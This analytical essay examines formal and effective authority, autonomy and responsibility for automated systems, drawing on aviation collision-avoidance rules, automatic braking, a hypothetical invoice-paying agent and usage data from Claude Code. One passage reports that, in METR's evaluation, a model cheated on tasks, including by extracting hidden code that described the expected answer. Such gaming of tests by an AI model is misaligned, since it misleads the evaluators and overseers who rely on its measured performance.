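The BFU recommended on 1 October 2002 that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of what a controller says. ICAO's council adopted new provisions on 13 March 2003, which took effect on 27 November that year. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, quotes the resulting rule that pilots shall follow the advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction.

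Even with a clear rule, the controller may not know that his authority has lapsed. The Zurich controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the advisories, and he could have learned of them only by radio. In 2004 the BFU therefore asked ICAO to start developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. Whenever final authority can pass from one party to another during a task, the party that loses it needs to find out quickly.

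### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal authority* is what the rules permit an actor to decide or do. *Effective authority* is what the actor can actually bring about. For example, a clerk who has an hour to veto each payment an agent makes has formal authority over every payment, but no effective authority over those made at 02:00 while she is asleep.

TCAS presents the opposite situation, because the rules give its advisories priority but the pilots hold the controls and can disregard them. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases from European airspace in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. In two of the seven most serious, a crew had not followed a resolution advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that crews don't always follow the rule. The wording of manuals may contribute. EASA's *ACAS II*, a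 bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they can see out of the window.

Requiring approval lets a person block any action, but they keep effective authority only if they examine what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

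Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of these requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits, so they do exercise judgement when they consider a whole plan, though a plan may also offer more to disagree with.

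A controlled study gives better evidence. An outside research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and at some point in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

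Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped by only about 0.6 percentage points.

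These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would block useful ones. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a much more careful group could still miss a large share of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

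Many users had also given up their formal authority to approve each command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. A company that reports "a developer approves every command" should therefore check the settings on its developers' machines.

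Overriding a system takes even more attention, because the person has to notice a problem without a prompt. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* quotes Pritchett's view that "human operators are poor monitors". She criticises systems that can't detect their own limits and request help, because their supervisors can only wait for something to go wrong and hope to intervene fast enough.

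An organisation can test who has effective authority. The invoice company could put ten false invoices among the large ones that the agent recommends paying and count how many the clerk refuses. It could test an override by starting a harmless payment at night and timing how long someone takes to stop it. If the clerk refuses only one of the ten false invoices, she still has formal authority over $2 million a month, but the agent's recommendations largely determine whether that money is paid.

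### Whether a person should always have the last word

Many designers accept the principle that a human must have final authority over a machine. Charles Billings stated an influential version for aviation in 1997. According to *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), people consider the human to be in command because they assume the human is responsible for the system's safety. The argument is attractive because it seems unfair to hold a pilot responsible for a flight if a machine can overrule her. It also gives everyone a simple answer about who decides in a crisis.

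Inagaki and Sheridan think the principle is right only in some circumstances. Humans can be distracted or misjudge a situation, and even a driver who understands it perfectly may have too little time to act. In that case, full authority doesn't enable her to prevent the accident, and it may be unwise to blame her just because she had it. They argue that a machine should sometimes take authority temporarily without being instructed to, and they use probabilities to show when this helps.

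Their simplest case is a car whose driver hasn't braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. The car's computer may either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Let *u* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it recognises that the driver isn't braking, and *q* the probability that a warned driver responds in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chance of preventing the accident is

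with a warning: *u* × *n* × *q*

with automatic braking: *u* × *n*

Automatic braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does, because it doesn't depend on the driver responding. With invented values of *u* = 0.95, *n* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.80, a warning prevents 74.5% of them and automatic braking prevents 93.1%. The gap depends on *q*, the probability that the driver responds in time. If drivers always did, automatic braking would have no safety benefit over a warning.

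False alarms are the obvious objection. If the computer wrongly detects danger, it will issue a needless warning in one design and make a needless emergency stop in the other, which might cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that the needless stop is more serious. They give its probability in a safe situation as *f* × *n*, where *f* is the probability that the computer wrongly detects danger when the situation is safe, but they don't weigh these mistakes against the accidents prevented.

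To extend the example, suppose there are a million occasions when the driver isn't braking, 100 of them are dangerous, and *f* is one in a thousand.

| Result over a million occasions | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 100 | About 74 | About 93 |
| Mistakes in safe situations | About 980 needless warnings | About 980 needless emergency stops |

Automatic braking prevents about 19 more accidents but causes 980 needless stops, or roughly 53 for each extra accident prevented. It is worth having if a needless stop does, on average, less than 1/53 of the harm of an accident (ignoring the annoyance of needless warnings). If engineers cut *f* to one in ten thousand, the number of needless stops per extra accident prevented would fall to about five. If drivers responded to 98% of warnings instead of 80%, it would rise to more than 500. Whether the machine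 should have final authority therefore depends on how rare real danger is, how often the machine is wrong, and how well people respond to warnings, so a general principle about command can't settle it.

If the computer waited longer before judging, it could collect more information and would raise fewer false alarms. But as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. In the example, waiting lowers both *f* and *q*, and both changes favour automatic braking, provided the brakes can still stop the car in time.

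Loss of command is a separate objection, and it is stronger when the machine prevents a person from acting. Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer could warn her, stiffen the steering wheel but still let her turn it, or ignore her steering for a moment. Ignoring her steering prevents the most accidents, but it also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because she then can't make a safe lane change.

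Inagaki and colleagues tested drivers' reactions in a simulator where the computer never made mistakes. The drivers accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept a car that blocked their steering, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike it stopping them from doing what they want. The stiffer wheel is a compromise because the driver can still override it.

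The two sides disagree less than they seem to if final authority is separated from change authority. Regulators decided in advance that a resolution advisory should take priority over a controller's instruction, and they can change that decision. Similarly, a carmaker that permits automatic braking decides in advance what the car may do in the last second before a crash. In both cases, people can still change the rules even though they have given up final authority in the moment. This doesn't fully answer Billings's concern, because his argument starts from the responsibility of the driver or pilot, who rarely writes the rules.

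Time pressure is a weak reason to give the invoice agent the final say on large payments, since a $20,000 payment can almost always wait until morning. It makes more sense to let the agent hold a payment that the clerk has released if the supplier's bank details changed the day before. A needless hold delays the payment by a few hours, while a missed fraud may cost the whole $20,000. If the clerk can lift the hold by giving a reason, she keeps the final say, much like the driver with the stiffer wheel.

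## Stating how independently the system runs over time

A statement of autonomy gives the time a system runs without human input or attention. Two agents with the same authority to pay small invoices without asking anyone can differ in autonomy. One may work in the afternoon while a clerk watches each payment, and the other at night while the finance staff are asleep.

### Which sense of "autonomy" to record

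Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two senses of autonomy, *self-sufficiency* (managing without help) and *self-directedness* (freedom from outside control), and a machine can have more of one than the other. They call it over-trust when people give a machine more freedom than its competence justifies, and under-reliance when people restrict a machine that could manage well alone. An invoice agent that misreads handwriting but is left to pay handwritten invoices all night is a case of over-trust.

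A description should use "autonomy" only for whether anyone is attending to the machine, because self-sufficiency belongs under ability and the part of self-directedness that concerns permission belongs under authority. This sense is narrow, but anyone with the agent's logs and the staff's working hours can check whether it applies.

Bradshaw and colleagues cite researchers who consider a system autonomous only if it generates its own goals. By that standard, the invoice agent has no autonomy, however many nights it runs. This definition is defensible, but it doesn't help the technician on call.

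Autonomy can also mean how little an actor depends on others. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a US Navy SEAL, whom people usually think of as highly autonomous. He relies on his team for much of what he does, and the team relies on the wider mission and on other units nearby. The invoice agent likewise depends on the purchasing staff who record the orders, even when it runs at 03:00 and they are all asleep. Such dependencies are worth listing as conditions for running alone, but not worth subtracting from the agent's autonomy, because almost nothing would count as autonomous by that standard.

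### Neglect time

A measure from robotics comes close to what a description needs. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's performance at a given moment, such as how fast it is approaching its target. This performance usually gets worse the longer the user ignores the robot. They set a minimum acceptable level and measure how long the robot stays above it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define *neglect time* as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold.

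Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a simple robot. Its user gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time to the next obstacle or turning point. Enlarging the field doesn't change the neglect time if the obstacles stay as far apart, but placing them closer together shortens it. The same probably holds for invoices. Doubling their number needn't shorten the time that staff can safely ignore the agent, but doubling the proportion in unfamiliar formats might.

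Neglect time depends on the required standard of performance as well as on the system. A company that tolerates one wrong payment in a hundred can leave its agent unattended for longer than a company that tolerates one in a thousand, so a neglect time means little without a stated standard.

Crandall and colleagues pair neglect time with *interaction time*, the expected time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. They call the pair the robot's *neglect tolerance*, although Olsen and Goodrich use that term for the neglect time alone. If *NT* is the neglect time and *IT* the interaction time, then

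share of the person's time that one robot takes = *IT* / (*IT* + *NT*)

largest number of robots one person can manage = 1 + *NT* / *IT*

If a robot has a neglect time of nine minutes and an interaction time of three, it takes a quarter of a person's time, so one person can manage four identical robots if their work doesn't affect one another. A long neglect time therefore saves little attention if each interaction takes hours. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that runs for a long time once its user has described the world and the desired behaviour in formal logic. Writing that description could easily take more effort than the robot saves.

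Researchers can measure neglect time in two ways. They can put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes acceptable progress. Or they can watch people use the robot and time the interval between one instruction and either the next instruction or a drop in performance below the acceptable level. The second method accounts for problems that a person notices before the robot detects them, such as a dead end. Its results also depend on trust, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

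Neglect time can also mislead. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. An invoice agent working at half speed would take fourteen hours instead of seven to finish its night's work, and would look twice as autonomous without doing any more work. It therefore helps to state how much the system does in a run as well as how long the run lasts.

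A more basic limitation is that neglect time, at least on the first method, measures how long people *could* ignore a machine. A description of a handover should also record how long they *do* ignore it and compare the two. If the invoice agent's payments become unacceptable after four hours, leaving it alone for seven hours is over-trust. If they stay acceptable for a month, having a technician check every ten minutes is probably under-reliance, unless a single error would be very costly.

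### What to write down

Four entries are enough for most systems. The company might fill them in like this for the payments that the agent releases itself:

| Entry | Invoices under $5,000 |
|---|---|
| Longest run without human input or attention | Seven hours, from 22:00 to 05:00, covering about 30 payments |
| Conditions under which this holds | Orders are on file, suppliers use familiar formats, and the bank's system is working |
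| What makes the agent stop or ask | An invoice with no matching order, or a lost connection to the bank |
| Longest time an error can stand unseen | Ten hours, from 22:00 to 08:00 |

The **longest run** without a human check should be stated rather than the average, because the risk lies in the long runs. It is easy to undercount, because a daily stop doesn't end the run if the system restarts automatically. The agent stops at 05:00 each day, but a timer restarts it in the evening. If staff read the log only on Mondays, the agent works for seven nights, or 49 hours, between checks of its small payments.

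How independently a system runs depends on its conditions, and any machine can appear autonomous if its task is constrained enough. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which works well indoors but isn't designed to measure outdoor temperatures in Antarctica. A change in an agent's tools or surroundings can also make an old figure for its independence worthless. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that its developer would have to renew after any such change.

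An agent that starts work at 22:00, meets an unmatched invoice at 22:10 and waits until 08:00 for an answer has been unattended for ten hours but has worked for only ten minutes. Another agent might set the invoice aside and continue with the rest, and a third might search for some way to pay it anyway. All three are unattended for the same length of time, but they could do very different amounts of damage by morning.

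**Unseen errors.** An error stands until somebody reads the log, so the time it can stand differs from the agent's running time. An error at 22:00 stands for ten hours and one at 05:00 for three, so if errors are spread evenly through the night, the average is six and a half. If staff read the log only on Mondays, the longest time rises from 10 hours to 154. With daily readings, the company could cut the longest time to seven hours by running the agent from 01:00 to 08:00, which would leave its running time unchanged. An automatic alarm would help only if it woke someone. All these figures assume that staff recognise the error when they read the log, and an error they overlook may stand until a supplier complains.

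### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe an agent's autonomy by what is left for its user to do. They imagine five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and computer, and all asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do | What the example agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
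| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct the whole workflow and approve any action the agent suggests | Suggests search queries and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, share out tasks and take over the agent's work at any time | Reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, perhaps with no means of taking over | Asks which areas of the literature to explore further |
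| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords and sign off consequential actions | Asks for access to an analysis tool and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | Delivers a finished report |

The model and tools stay the same in all five versions, so the example supports Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They accept that capability can influence autonomy, but argue that improving a model doesn't oblige anyone to supervise it less.

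The argument is convincing, but the scale's levels differ mainly in who plans, who must approve and who can take control, rather than in how long the agent runs. Planning is part of the work, while approving and taking control are forms of authority. Levels 3 and 5 mention long time horizons, but no level specifies a number of hours. A level 5 agent might finish in a minute, while a level 4 agent might run alone for a week if nothing it encounters needs approval.

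The paper's own calculator agent has a single tool and does sums in the background without supervision. If its user can only read its log and switch it off, it fits level 5. If the developer adds a button that lets the user take over the calculations, the agent no longer fits level 5, even if the user never presses the button and the agent runs unsupervised for exactly as long as before.

Feng and colleagues could reply that they define autonomy by how an agent is *designed* to operate, whatever its users do. That is reasonable for a developer deciding which controls to build. Someone describing a working system still needs to state the hours, and should put the user's powers in the statement of authority.

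Other scales have the same feature. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces four grades of "action autonomy" from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. At the lowest grade, the system only makes recommendations. At the second it acts if a human approves, at the third it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. These grades are close to Miller's Recommend, Approval, Override and Full, which he presented as amounts of authority.

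Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to test an agent's level. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. Its level depends on the least user involvement it needs to succeed. This method usefully records what the user actually does. But an agent can fail the first round because it is designed to wait for consent or because it can't do the tasks well enough alone, and the result doesn't show which. An agent with a better model could move up a level with no change in design, which fits poorly with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate.

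### How long people leave a coding agent running

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs in real interactive sessions. It measures each *turn* from when the agent starts working to when it stops. A turn may end because the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

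Anthropic observes that the rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. If the model's capability alone determined how long the agent ran, jumps would be likely. The company suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The smooth rise gives some support for treating autonomy separately from capability, though it can't show how much each cause mattered.

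Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it appears less autonomous, just as the slow robot appeared more autonomous. One version of Claude produces output 2.5 times faster than the regular one, so it would finish a 45-minute turn in 18 minutes if the turn consisted entirely of producing output. Counting actions avoids this problem. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Users whom the researchers' classifier rated as novices at the task got about five actions per instruction, and those it rated as experts got about twelve.

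Neither measure shows whether the user was watching. During a 45-minute turn, someone may read every line or leave the room. Both measures come only from interactive sessions, so they exclude agents that are started by software and run without a user in the session. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and it would include an agent like the one paying invoices. The company also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, some apparently with no person involved, but it could not link those actions into runs and time them. The longest unattended runs probably last much longer than 45 minutes.

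The data on approving and interrupting give some idea of how closely people supervise:

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users trust the agent more but also interrupt it more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. A new user checks each action beforehand and has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In terms of authority, experienced users give up approval and rely on override, so automatic approval is poor evidence that nobody is paying attention.

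The change has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they preferred. Anthropic has since changed that default for many users. People who reach 750 sessions may always have been different from those who gave up after ten. And a user who doesn't interrupt the other 91% of turns may be satisfied with the work or may be away.

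The agent's own stops matter too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons:

- The most common reason for the agent to stop, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.
- In 12% of cases it needed a password or other access, and in 11% it wanted approval or confirmation.
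- When users interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Few of the agent's stops were requests for approval, so giving it wider permission would probably prevent only a small share of its stops. It would still stop when it was unsure what the user wanted. This is a practical reason to record what makes a system stop separately from what it is allowed to do.

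Anthropic concludes that people allow its models less autonomy than the models can handle. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The conclusion may be right for programming, where people can often test the result immediately. It is less certain for payments, and Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply to other fields. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in customers using it more freely.

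### Why a time horizon is not a running time

The best-known figure in hours for AI agents is the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 50% time horizon measures difficulty. It is the length of task, in time taken by a human expert, that METR predicts a model would have a 50% chance of completing. People easily mistake it for the time an agent can run alone, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents can do.

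Anthropic compares METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of unused autonomy. The five hours are a person's working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas users of Claude Code interrupt the agent and answer its questions.

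A system's running time can differ greatly from its model's horizon, as with the invoice agent. A person took about ten minutes over each invoice, so the agent's model only needs to manage ten-minute tasks. The agent runs for seven hours because it handles many separate invoices, and a mistake on one needn't spoil the next. Conversely, a model with a horizon of several hours would run for only seconds at a time if its developer made it consult the user before each action.

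The success rate matters as well. A model with a 50% horizon of ten minutes might get about 450 of the month's 900 small payments wrong. Even 99% reliability would leave nine wrong. A company would therefore want to know the 99% horizon, but METR (2026) explains that this is hard to measure because it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and almost none could be faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model's score at 98%, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

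A horizon also depends on what the testers count as success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Running time doesn't, because it measures how long an agent runs whether or not it cheats.

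METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and again reports capability evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

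Longer tasks make the horizon more informative about difficulty, but it still doesn't measure independence. In its January note, METR says that every task in its suite was then self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A model could therefore have a horizon of several months on self-contained tasks and still be unable to do a months-long job without regular contact with colleagues.

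## Stating who answers for the outcome

Someone has to answer for the payments the invoice agent makes, however long it runs by itself. A statement of responsibility names that person or organisation before the agent starts work. The statement is harder to write than it looks because "responsible" has several meanings, and people often switch between them after something goes wrong.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

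Suppose a fraudster poses as one of the company's suppliers and asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. An employee in the purchasing department enters the new account number without telephoning the supplier, although the company's rules require the call. That night, the agent pays a genuine $4,800 invoice into the fraudster's account. Anyone who asks who was responsible may mean one of four things:

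| Meaning | The question | The answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose actions brought the loss about? | The fraudster, the employee and the agent |
| Duty | Whose job was it to see that the payment was right? | The finance controller |
| Blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | The fraudster, and the employee if she knew the rule and had time to follow it |
| Legal liability | Who must pay, or face a penalty? | The fraudster, if anyone finds him. Meanwhile the company probably still owes the supplier $4,800. |

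The controller had the duty but did nothing to cause the loss, and may deserve no blame, yet must still explain to the directors how the loss happened and what will change. That obligation is accountability, and a person can meet it without having done anything wrong.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, draw nearly the same distinctions, between role, causal, moral and legal responsibility. They point out that an operator's assigned role doesn't show how much the operator's actions affect the result. A company can make someone responsible for a machine without giving that person any influence over it.

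The duty has to come first because, according to researchers who work on highly automated cars, it is meant to motivate certain actions before anyone judges the result. If the company chose the controller only after the fraud, it would have someone to question, but nobody would have had a reason to check the payments. The same researchers distinguish the responsibility a person feels from the responsibility others assign, and the two can differ. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later model of human control over machines, lists accountability separately from responsibility.

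The claim by Bradshaw and colleagues that only people bear responsibility doesn't quite describe how people react. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports ratings of how much responsibility and punishment AI systems and robots deserve, and, as the title suggests, people do want to punish AI. The claim is much better as a rule for arranging work. An invoice agent has no money to repay a supplier and no job to lose, so naming it as responsible would leave the loss with whoever suffered it. The rule also needs to cover organisations, since companies can owe duties and pay damages.

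### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that someone can always fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. They then lack the necessary control, so blaming them would be unfair. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either. Society must then choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

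The invoice agent could produce such a case by paying a false invoice one night in a format that no tester had thought of. The vendor could not have foreseen the error, the controller cannot inspect the model's reasoning, and the clerk is asleep when the agent pays.

One reply is that people remain in charge even when the machine does most of the work. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* attributes this view to the philosopher Sven Nyholm. On his view, humans set an automated car's goals, start it and supervise it, so the car acts as a junior partner and the humans should answer for the result. Matthias could object that people can supervise a machine without controlling it, as the sleeping clerk shows.

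But the controller chose to run the agent, and could have chosen otherwise. Suppose tests show that the agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong. At 900 payments a month, averaging $800 each, the controller can expect about 11 wrong payments a year, costing roughly $8,600, without knowing which ones they will be. A controller who accepts that figure has decided to bear a known risk and can fairly answer for it. This argument applies to much of what people call unpredictable. It is weaker when the agent fails in an entirely new way, because there was no known error rate to accept.

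The same paper describes John Danaher's concern about punishment. Robots can cause injury, but they lack the beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons that would make them fit to blame. People who want someone punished may then have no proper target, even if an insurer has paid for the damage, and they may blame the wrong person. Douer and Meyer mention the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who carries the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

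Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is four problems. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain to those affected why the machine acted as it did, or nobody from whom the public can demand an explanation when an official body uses the machine. The people who build and run the machine may also not feel obliged to prevent harm. These problems need different remedies. For example, insurance compensates a supplier without giving her an explanation, and a complete log may show everything that happened without making anyone more careful.

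A more direct solution is for somebody to accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, 2015) proposes this for autonomous weapons. A sufficiently senior officer would agree to answer for whatever the weapon does, including things the officer can't predict. An obvious objection is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. If the officer did everything possible to prevent the harm, punishment seems merely symbolic.

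The objection holds for blame. Matthias is probably right that nobody deserves blame for some failures, though the same is true of many accidents that involve no learning machine. However, people can create the other kinds of responsibility by deciding to. A company can give someone the duty to watch an agent, require that person to report on its failures, and agree who will pay for them, without first settling whether anyone would deserve punishment.

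### How much did the human influence the decision?

A clerk who releases a bad payment may say that she only did what the agent recommended. Douer and Meyer's measure shows how far this is true over many decisions. It uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result known in advance has zero.

Let *X* be the human's choice and *Y* the machine's advice. *H(X)* is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone knows the advice, and *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty left once the advice is known. When the human has the last word, the human's share is

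share = *H(X|Y)* / *H(X)* = [*H(X,Y)* − *H(Y)*] / *H(X)*

where *H(X,Y)* is the entropy of the choice and the advice taken together. The share is therefore the proportion of the uncertainty in the final choice that the machine's output leaves open. In the general version, *X* is replaced by the action finally taken, and *Y* by everything the machine sensed, concluded and selected.

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 invoices. The agent advises paying half of them and refusing the other half, and she departs from its advice 5% of the time in each direction:

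| | Clerk pays | Clerk refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent advises paying | 475 | 25 |
| Agent advises refusing | 25 | 475 |

She pays 500 invoices and refuses 500, so *H(X)* is one bit. Anyone who knows the agent's advice can predict her choice with 95% confidence, which leaves

*H(X|Y)* = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Her share is 0.29 / 1, or 29%. It is much larger than 5% because even a small chance of disagreement leaves a fair amount of uncertainty about each choice.

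The result also depends on the mix of invoices. If the agent advised paying 90% of them and the clerk still departed from 5% of each kind of advice, she would pay 86%. Her choices would be easier to guess even without the advice, so *H(X)* would fall to 0.58 bits, while *H(X|Y)* would stay at 0.29. Her share would rise to 49% even though she disagreed just as often. Anyone who compares two clerks should first check that they handle similar invoices.

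A clerk who always follows the advice scores zero, and so does one who always does the opposite, because in both cases the advice perfectly predicts her choice. A clerk who ignores the invoices and tosses a coin scores 100%. The measure therefore describes statistical influence on the decision, which is a form of causal responsibility, but doesn't measure care or duty. A clerk could score zero by clicking "approve" without looking, or by checking every invoice and finding that the agent was right each time. Either way, the company gave her the duty to see that the payments were right, so she has to answer for them. If some of the invoices were false, the fact that she always agreed with the agent would be part of the evidence against her.

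An older measure gives the same clerk a different score. Douer and Meyer describe a model in which a person's responsibility for a single event is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the person's action decisive. When the clerk releases a large payment, she could have stopped it simply by refusing, so *N* is zero and her score is one. She can therefore score zero for her influence over a year of decisions and one, the maximum, for each payment that went out. Both scores are correct, because the first measures how predictable her decisions were and the second measures whether a particular decision mattered.

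Douer and Meyer prefer an average over many future events because they want to help people design systems and because the older model requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. Their 2023 paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, adds three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction. An investigator would find these more useful than the average.

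The average also requires stable behaviour and good knowledge of the probabilities. A new version of the invoice agent's model could change both the agent's advice and how often the clerk follows it, in which case the old score would no longer apply.

People don't always take the share that would produce the best results. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automatic system's classification. Half had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student worked with both an accurate system, right 87% of the time, and a weaker one, right 69% of the time.

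| Student's task | System | Share with the best use of both sources | Average share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task and the accurate system interfered far too much. They were worse than the system alone at telling good items from bad, so they would have done better by copying the light. A company that wants its clerk to have more influence should therefore check whether her changes improve the decisions.

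*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), by the same research group, found that people who use a system much more capable than they are may correctly feel that they contribute little. Outsiders such as their managers may overrate that contribution and hold the users responsible for a bad outcome even though the users were right to trust the system.

### Whether being accountable makes people more careful

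Assigning responsibility beforehand is supposed to change how people work, which is desirable because machines can make people less attentive. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a related effect called *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with other people or with an automated system.

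In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka reports an experiment for NASA in which she measured how much attention people lose. She gave 80 students a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half also had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

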